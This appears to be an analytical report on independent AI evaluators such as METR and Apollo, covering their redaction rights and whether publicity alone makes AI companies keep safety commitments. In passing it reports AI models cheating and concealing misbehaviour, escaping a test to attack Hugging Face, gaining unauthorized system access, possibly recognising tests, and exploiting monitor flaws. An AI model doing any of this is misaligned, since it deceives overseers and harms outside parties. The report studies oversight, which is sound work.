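| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, where the text relies on non-public information | Confidential information, by informal understanding | METR published a note explaining OpenAI's rights |
| METR under Anthropic's October 2026 terms | No | Certain categories of sensitive information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether it mattered |
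| Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators | Yes | Whatever it does not approve | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Only for information from staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public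 information.

One of METR's conclusions was reassuring and relied on exactly this kind of information. OpenAI had shared examples from its own internal use of the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and METR reasoned that a company able to catch these problems would probably catch worse ones too. If METR had instead concluded from the same examples that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, it would have had to rely on an informal understanding to publish that conclusion. A company never needs to veto a reassuring report, so the absence of any changes is limited evidence that the veto was harmless.

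METR had worked under similar terms before. After its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, readers asked what METR had left out, and Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. The list was more useful than a general assurance because readers could judge for themselves whether the missing items sounded important.

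*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes the end of Anthropic's veto over METR in October, and EconoTimes notes that the company kept the power to require certain redactions. This is an improvement because redactions leave visible gaps, while a veto can hide a whole report. But it applies only to METR. A biological weapons specialist with narrower rights might discover something more alarming than METR does and be less free to publish it.

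### What employees tell an evaluator

Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI. One will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and the other will cover testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

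In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it was slowing down a training run. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and publish what it finds. If not, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the monitor was off. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

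OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule. Employees can be wrong about what other teams do, and a report that repeated their guesses would be unfair to the company and mislead readers. A formal attestation is also better evidence than an informal remark, because the company has to stand behind it.

However, journalists can publish without the subject's agreement once they have that second source or decide that the first is reliable enough. Apollo can do so only if it finds the proof itself, and how much it can find depends on the access OpenAI gives it. The rule therefore gets stricter as access narrows. Asking for an attestation could also expose the engineer if only three people knew the monitor was off.

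The right to disclose a refusal is more valuable the more specific Apollo can be about what OpenAI refused. Readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to attest to some information." They would learn much more if Apollo wrote that OpenAI had declined to attest to when a particular monitor was running.

### How METR's report on Anthropic lost most of its evidence

The fullest test of these arrangements so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's private report was about 100 pages long. In the public version of 5 November 2026, METR could give its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

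Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. That is broader than the specific categories in the October terms, perhaps because the study began in August, before Anthropic announced them. Almost everything METR learned inside the company was non-public, so Anthropic could have redacted nearly all of METR's new evidence.

Readers still received substantial detail. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

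The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, scores had risen only 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration in its figures, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

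METR also published some of what Anthropic's staff had told it. According to Brinsa, employees answering informal polls on the company's messaging system estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Nobody had measured the staff's speed, and people can finish their own tasks much faster while the company still waits for a long training run.

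From this public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the pace of progress had risen only slightly or that it had nearly tripled. METR's estimate that the pace had about doubled also relied on confidential evidence. Even with that evidence, METR's team did not all agree, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. Readers who have not seen the confidential evidence cannot tell which side they would have taken.

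To show where the gaps were, METR went beyond a simple materiality statement and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the companion review of Anthropic's risk report describes all the redactions that mattered to the review's conclusions. For the main assessment, METR found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

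American courts demand a similar list when a government agency withholds documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must describe what it is withholding and justify each part, and a judge can read the originals in private and order their release. METR's readers get a list, but neither they nor METR can appeal to a judge.

METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They have to trust that the confidential evidence supports the conclusions, that METR chose sensibly between several plausible readings of it, and that METR would have told them if a redaction had made the public version misleading. METR's friendships and funding matter most here, because readers could largely ignore them if they could inspect the evidence themselves. Readers therefore need to know more about METR when Anthropic redacts more.

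People are already relying on these conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment persuaded many readers that AI could begin to improve itself rapidly sooner than they had thought. One of its central conclusions, he says, is that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and he regrets the redactions on this point. If METR is right, governments may have very little time to prepare, so other researchers would normally want to examine the evidence.

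### Are the companies' reasons good enough?

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

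Anthropic has a better argument for keeping a trade secret than companies usually do. If Amodei is right that the industry is already moving too fast, a report explaining how Anthropic sped up its research could make the danger worse. Even a bare number can help competitors by showing them that an approach is worth trying. Trade secrets also lose their legal protection once they become public, so Anthropic could not undo a mistaken disclosure.

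But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decides what to redact. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a figure because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its right to remove passages simply to avoid embarrassment. METR calculated from the private risk report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the company's public statement that it was below two. Anthropic let METR publish this, along with the finding that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company trying mainly to protect its reputation would probably have removed these passages first, but outsiders cannot compare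 them with what Anthropic did remove.

Security is a strong reason for redaction when a report describes an exploitable weakness. METR found flaws in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their models, and publishing the details immediately could help an intruder or a model avoid detection. This reason weakens once the company has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a problem before publishing the details. AI companies and evaluators could agree on a similar deadline.

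Companies may also want to protect legal privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. An American company usually loses this privilege over a document if it shows the document to an outsider, even if nothing is published. A company facing lawsuits after an accident could therefore have good reason to keep its lawyers' analysis from METR. Congress solved this problem for bank examiners with a law that lets banks show them privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Legislators could do the same for AI evaluators. Until they do, privilege can justify withholding a lawyer's advice but not the underlying facts, such as which monitor failed and when.

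Evaluators can also judge the redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the original and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with its public reasons (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, however, drew on passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report but did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave evidence out.

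An evaluator's opinion of the redactions is more useful than a materiality statement alone, because readers learn not only that something important is missing but also whether a well-informed outsider thinks the company had a good reason to remove it. It would also help if Apollo or Transluce could read METR's private report and publish whether it agreed with the conclusions. Readers would then no longer have to depend on one organisation's judgement, and Anthropic's competitors would learn nothing new.

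The company could also agree to a date on which each redaction expires. Frontier AI research moves so quickly that the methods Anthropic used in October 2026 may be of little use to a competitor by the end of 2027. If Anthropic released the missing evidence then, other researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly. Knowing in advance that somebody would check would give Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly and METR a reason to be careful in its claims.

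## Whether publicity alone can make a company keep its word

A company can read a complete and careful report on its broken promise and carry on as before. A sceptic about publish-only reviewers could argue as follows:

1. A company keeps a costly promise only if breaking it would cost more.
2. Bad publicity costs the company little.
3. The reviewer can do nothing except publish.
4. Review without sanctions therefore cannot make a company keep a costly promise.

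The conclusion follows from the three premises. Each premise is partly true, but all three describe some breaches much better than others.

### Faults that a company would rather fix

Broken promises are often unintentional, as when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, but the sceptic assumes that the company chose to break its word. When the breach is unintentional, the company needs someone to tell it about the fault more than it needs a threat. It will probably want to fix a flaw that lets its own models escape, whether or not anyone publishes a report. Publication can still help, because other companies may have the same flaw.

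A sceptic can fairly reply that helping a willing company keep its commitments is not enforcement. A safety commitment matters most when keeping it would delay a valuable product, and a company that breaks its commitment in that situation usually does so knowingly.

A company's staff may disagree about whether to keep a safety commitment, and an outside finding can help those who want to keep it. Suppose the head of safety wants three more weeks of tests before a launch, and the head of product wants to launch on Monday. METR tells them both that launching on Monday would break the company's safety framework and that it will say so publicly. The head of safety can now take an outsider's finding to the chief executive or the board, and whoever approves the launch will struggle to claim later that nobody warned them. The publicity might do the company very little harm but still end that person's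 career. But a finding helps in this way only while somebody inside the company wants to use it.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Bad publicity can be very expensive. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined how share prices reacted when British regulators announced that they had penalised a firm. They started from all 341 enforcement announcements by the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange between January 2001 and January 2011. In those years the regulators announced a case only after they had finished the investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine together. This made it easier to separate the cost of the fine from the damage to the firm's reputation.

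The reputational damage was nearly nine times the size of the fines, but only firms that had harmed their own customers or investors suffered it. When a firm had harmed people it did no business with, for example through lapses in preventing money laundering, its share price did not react. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

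Publicity is less likely to deter an AI company from risking a catastrophe than from harming its own customers. Customers whose data is leaked can take their business elsewhere. If the company skips a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, it puts everyone at risk, and most of those people have no business to withdraw. Its customers may even benefit in the short run, because they get the new model sooner.

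The British figures probably also overstate what a reviewer like METR could achieve. Investors reacted to a regulator that had established the facts and imposed a penalty, whereas an AI company can dispute METR's findings the day they are published.

Investors in an AI company might worry about a broken safety promise if they saw it as a sign of poor management or expected new laws to follow. But they also share in the profits from an early launch. Insurers have a clearer reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they may have to pay when the company is liable for it. An insurer that read about an unmonitored model could charge the company more or refuse to cover the losses. This would make the company pay for some of the risk it creates, though only for harms for which a court would hold it liable and that an insurer could afford to cover.

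The claim that publicity about a breach does a company little harm is too broad, but it is most plausible for the breaches that people worried about catastrophic risk fear most.

### People with more power than the reviewer

A reviewer that can only publish its findings may have readers with the power to act on them. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The institute could not close a plant. But King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that on two occasions it gave its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote a description of the commission as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators had good reason to listen to the institute because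 they knew the commission might act on its assessments.

AI companies have fewer regulators to fear, so a reviewer's most powerful readers may be legislators, who could create a regulator. But legislators tend to act late. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) describes how American mining law developed. Congress created a mine safety agency in 1977 after a fire killed 91 workers, passed another law in 2006 after two accidents killed 14, and acted again in 2010 after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29. By then the agency had been publishing mines' violations on its website for a decade.

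A public record of violations did not lead Congress to act before the explosion. Such records may be more useful after an accident, when legislators want to know who ignored a warning and what a new law should require. An AI company that expects this has some reason to take METR's findings seriously now. But the reason is weak if the company thinks an accident is unlikely, or that it will have beaten its competitors by the time Congress acts.

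The sceptic is therefore right that METR can only publish, but this matters less when somebody with the power to act is reading.

### A simple model of deterrence

How much publicity can achieve depends on a few quantities. Economists often model crime by comparing what an offender gains with the punishment they can expect, and the same approach works for a broken promise. The prospect of exposure deters a breach when:

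**d × r × (L + F) > G**

- *d* is the chance that the reviewer detects the breach.
- *r* is the chance that the finding reaches people who can make the company pay for it.
- *L* is the loss from bad publicity.
- *F* is the formal sanction, such as a fine.
- *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

In a hypothetical example, a company would gain 100 by launching a model without finishing the tests it promised. The reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing, and if it does, there is a 40% chance that the finding reaches the people who matter. In that case the company loses 200 in business but pays no fine. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 200, or 40, which is less than the gain of 100, so the company comes out ahead by breaking its promise.

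| Invented case, with a gain of 100 | d | r | L | F | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| The reviewer detects every breach | 1 | 0.4 | 200 | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone who matters hears of the finding | 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| A regulator adds a fine of 300 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Detection and reach both rise to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 200 | 0 | 128 |

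Raising *r* to 1 or adding a fine of 300 only brings the company to the point where it neither gains nor loses by breaking its promise. With perfect detection alone, it would still gain. If these numbers were realistic, giving METR unlimited access to the company would not deter the breach unless more people also paid attention to METR's findings. Because the quantities multiply, moderate improvements in both detection and reach work better here than perfecting either one.

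The example also understates what a well-designed sanction could do, because it assumes that the company pays the fine only if the finding reaches the right people. If the reviewer had to report every breach it found to a regulator, and the regulator had to impose the fine, the fine would no longer depend on *r*. A fine of 120 would then be enough to break even, since 0.5 × (0.4 × 200 + 120) = 100.

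Several problems with current reviews can be described with the model's variables. A vague promise lowers *d*, because the reviewer cannot show that the company broke it. Redactions can lower *r* and *L*, because readers pay less attention to a claim without evidence. Competition raises *G*. If launching a month early were worth 1,000 to the company, a publicity loss of 200 could not deter the company even if detection and attention were certain.

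The model leaves out faults that nobody knew about and disputes among staff, so it underestimates what review can achieve in those cases. It also leaves out the possibility that the company rewrites the promise before breaking it. The company would then face only the embarrassment of weakening a promise, which may do it much less harm than being caught in a breach. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities for AI companies, but other industries provide some evidence of how these factors operate.

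### Chemical companies that policed themselves

The American chemical industry once faced a problem much like the one AI companies face. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company could also hurt the careful ones.

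In October 1989, the chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Like many AI safety frameworks, the codes gave companies a great deal of discretion over how to comply. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum reduction. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

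Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, signed by the company's chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. It relied on embarrassment instead, an approach that a member of its board called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It brought executives together in meetings where the leading companies could put pressure on the laggards.

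Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then do as little as possible. Others thought that shame, new professional norms and advice from better-run companies would improve behaviour without penalties.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with a federal database of the toxic emissions that factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured whether each facility was getting better or worse relative to that estimate.

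Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and in the simpler statistical models they improved significantly more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm. They also found that companies with dirtier plants than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. They suggest membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad companies when all of them can point to the same code.

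The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Publicity may therefore have led chemical companies to pollute less, even though Responsible Care did not. After 1990, companies outside the programme began to improve faster while members continued at their old pace, possibly because campaigners concentrated on companies that had not joined.

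These results are a strong warning about voluntary codes but weaker evidence about outside review, because the programme did not yet have any. In a piece for Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, the research with Lenox played a direct part in improving Responsible Care. The programme became a closer comparison in 2005, when it began requiring every member to obtain third-party certification.

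*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after third-party certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

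Public criticism thus seems to have helped persuade an industry to bring in outside reviewers, who then made no measurable difference to its pollution or accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so certification could have prevented a few without the economists detecting it. But the result should worry anyone who expects much from the annual compliance review Anthropic has promised. Certifiers in the chemical industry examine a company's management system, and a company with an excellent system for managing pollution can still emit a lot of it.

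The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, still presents these audits as a strength. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It does not compare members with companies outside the programme, so readers cannot tell whether the audits contributed to the reduction.

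King thinks impartial evaluation is necessary for self-regulation to work but is not enough. In King's account for Tuck School of Business, the more effective programmes also discipline their members, using either the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside review achieved much more in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a regulator could act on the results. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to commission a yearly audit. Under the usual system, a plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. A plant that dislikes its auditor's readings can hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Some auditors sold reports for as little as $200 to $300, less than proper measurements would have cost.

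Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected about half the plants for the new system, which ran for two years from 2009, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
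- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, nearly twice the usual price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system and found widespread cheating. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would be unlikely to attract attention.

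Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest people, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their honesty depended on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work.

Truthful reports also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary between plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the legal standard hardly changed.

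The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power less than 10% of the time when inspectors found it slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found it more than ten times over. These were real threats, since about a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one just over the limit. In terms of the deterrence model, the reform raised the chance of detection for every plant, but pollution fell mainly where the formal sanction was large.

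The dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest ways to clean up, so this is not conclusive. But Duflo and colleagues expected plants to respond only if truthful reports would lead to penalties costing more than reducing pollution.

The evidence about honesty carries over to AI fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, but the experiment supports having someone other than the company assign the evaluator and having a second team repeat some of the work. It offers less support for pooled funding by itself, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the main changes together and could not separate their effects. Repeating the work would be harder in AI because evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model would resist human control, whereas two engineers can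 measure the same chimney with the same instrument.

The finding that pollution fell applies much less well to voluntary AI commitments. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the experiment involved no publicity. The experiment is good evidence for making METR more independent, but not for expecting a company to change its conduct as a result.

### When publicity did change conduct

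The best evidence against the sceptic comes from two American policies that made safety violations better known without increasing the fines for them.

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violations. OSHA did this when an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). David Michaels, who led the agency at the time, hoped the publicity would deter other employers in the same industry and area.

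The cut-off created a natural experiment, because an employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first is likely to appear in a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this rule to estimate the effect of the publicity on other workplaces, and found that they complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, a release sent to the local newspaper could improve compliance at other facilities by 73%. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release did.

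Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Staff who read about dangerous conditions at a nearby factory might demand changes at their own, or leave. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective, though workers can use social media to publicise bad practices.

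Johnson's result is one of the more encouraging ones for AI evaluators. Leading AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, who can find another job much more easily than most factory workers. A report that a company had broken a safety promise could hurt it even if no customer cared, as long as enough of its researchers did. However, Johnson studied dangers to the workers themselves. AI researchers would have to act on a danger to everyone, and some own shares that would rise in value with an early launch.

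The other policy followed the Upper Big Branch explosion. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia complained that nothing required companies to publish their safety records, although the mine safety agency had been posting them online since 2000. Few people visited the agency's website, and anyone who did had to add up the records of separate mines to judge the company that owned them. Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking, to require mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. If an inspector ordered them to deal with an imminent danger, they also had to announce the order within four business days.

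The rule revealed almost nothing that the agency had not already published, so it is a good test of whether it matters who hears about a violation. Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners were covered by the rule, 151 owners in all, with mines whose owners were not. After the change, violations per hour of inspection fell 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell 13%.

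At coal mines, where Christensen and colleagues could measure output reliably, these improvements reduced miners' hourly output, which raised labour costs by the equivalent of about 0.9% of revenue. Companies were therefore willing to pay for safety because more people could see their records, contrary to the sceptic's claim.

Investors may have been part of the reason. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible. The reaction was larger than when the same kind of violation appeared only on the agency's website. Managers may also have found it harder to deny knowing about a danger they had reported to their shareholders.

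The explosion itself might have frightened large mining companies into behaving better, even without the new rule. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at the 2006 mining law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to that law in the same way, so the explosion alone is less likely to explain why they diverged after 2010.

In the deterrence model, the mining rule mainly raised *r*. Most mining investors never looked at the agency's database, and most people who matter to an AI company will never read a long technical assessment on an evaluator's website. AI evaluators could try something similar to the mining rule with little effort. METR could send its findings to every employee of the company it reviewed, and a publicly traded company could include them in its annual report.

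But neither American policy tested publicity without a regulator. OSHA and the mine safety agency could legally inspect workplaces, and they publicised violations of laws that the companies could not rewrite. Both could impose fines, and mine inspectors could order a dangerous mine to close. The added publicity changed conduct without any increase in these powers, but it may have worked partly because the powers existed. An AI company can more easily tell its staff that METR has misunderstood an ambiguous promise than a mine owner can explain away an official order stating that its miners are in imminent danger.

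## What reviews of AI companies have found and what the companies did next

Outsiders have published detailed reviews of AI companies only since 2025. METR wrote most of them and has followed Anthropic more closely than any other company. It often records what it told Anthropic and what Anthropic then changed, so readers can sometimes see how a company responds to a reviewer that cannot punish it.

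### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an early attempt to check the companies' promises, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the seven original signatories and nine companies that joined later. They broke the eight White House commitments into more specific indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them, using only public information.

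OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that the company protected its model weights. The company might still have protected them well and withheld the details, since publishing them could help a thief. The scores therefore measured disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

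Later studies measured different things, so they can't show whether companies keep more of their promises now than they did in 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of companies' safety frameworks, and OpenAI got 33%. The difference between this score and its earlier 83% doesn't show that OpenAI became less safe. METR's review of four companies in early 2026 covered how they used and monitored AI internally, but gave no scores.

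### A wrong answer in the 2025 pilot

METR can go further than this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because it can ask the company questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a trial report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The public was already using both models when METR began its official review on 20 August 2025.

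METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it. It also sent the company a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on and asked it to confirm each one. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one such interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One question was whether training had put pressure on the models' chains of thought, since such pressure can make them a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic first said the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

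This is the best-documented case of a reviewer correcting what a company believed about its own models. METR did not need to threaten Anthropic, because the company seems to have given the wrong answer by mistake.

Anthropic dealt with many of METR's other criticisms before publication. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. The comparison is rough, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had also fixed some that METR raised in conversation. The three significant issues left were:

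- The models might be able to hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing.
- They might recognise when someone was testing them.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train a later model.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. It had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and the company suggested steps towards this for future models.

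METR's question led to a correction of the 2025 report, but Anthropic continued to expose chain-of-thought reasoning to grading pressure. It has since disclosed more cases, including the error that affected 8% of training episodes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" among the mistakes the company revealed.

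### Two reports on Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access similar to what it had the year before, including the unredacted text and written answers to its questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

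METR's main doubt was about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 behaves as intended. The model might have recognised the tests and behaved better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR admitted that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators can reasonably use such evidence once it exists, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model.

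The absence of known incidents also depended on Anthropic's ability to notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so neither organisation knew about the intrusion when METR wrote its review. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, because the intrusion had happened in a test.

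Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, about three weeks after the first version. METR reviewed both and advised readers to rely on its review of the first. In the 2025 pilot, METR had published only its review of the final version, so readers could see how many issues Anthropic had fixed but could not read about most of them. In 2026 METR published both reviews, which let readers see what Anthropic had originally considered good enough.

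METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR explains that Anthropic's models were by then doing too well on most of its tests of autonomy for the results to be informative. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

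METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", and with only 16 people surveyed, each answer accounted for about six percentage points.

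METR also objected, more basically, that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed it up before then.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. In METR's view, then, the report did not show that its conclusion was right. This is a serious weakness in a risk report, because the same kind of survey might look just as reassuring for a dangerous model.

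Anthropic prepared changes to the section, and METR reviewed them too. The updated case still relied mainly on the survey, and METR again found it inadequate.

By August, Anthropic had better measurements. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test that estimates how well Anthropic's models could substitute for its researchers, and that an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8%. METR's review may have encouraged the new measurements, since METR had recommended reporting other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. But Anthropic needed them anyway, because the old tests were no longer adequate for its models.

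### Agreement and doubt in autumn 2026

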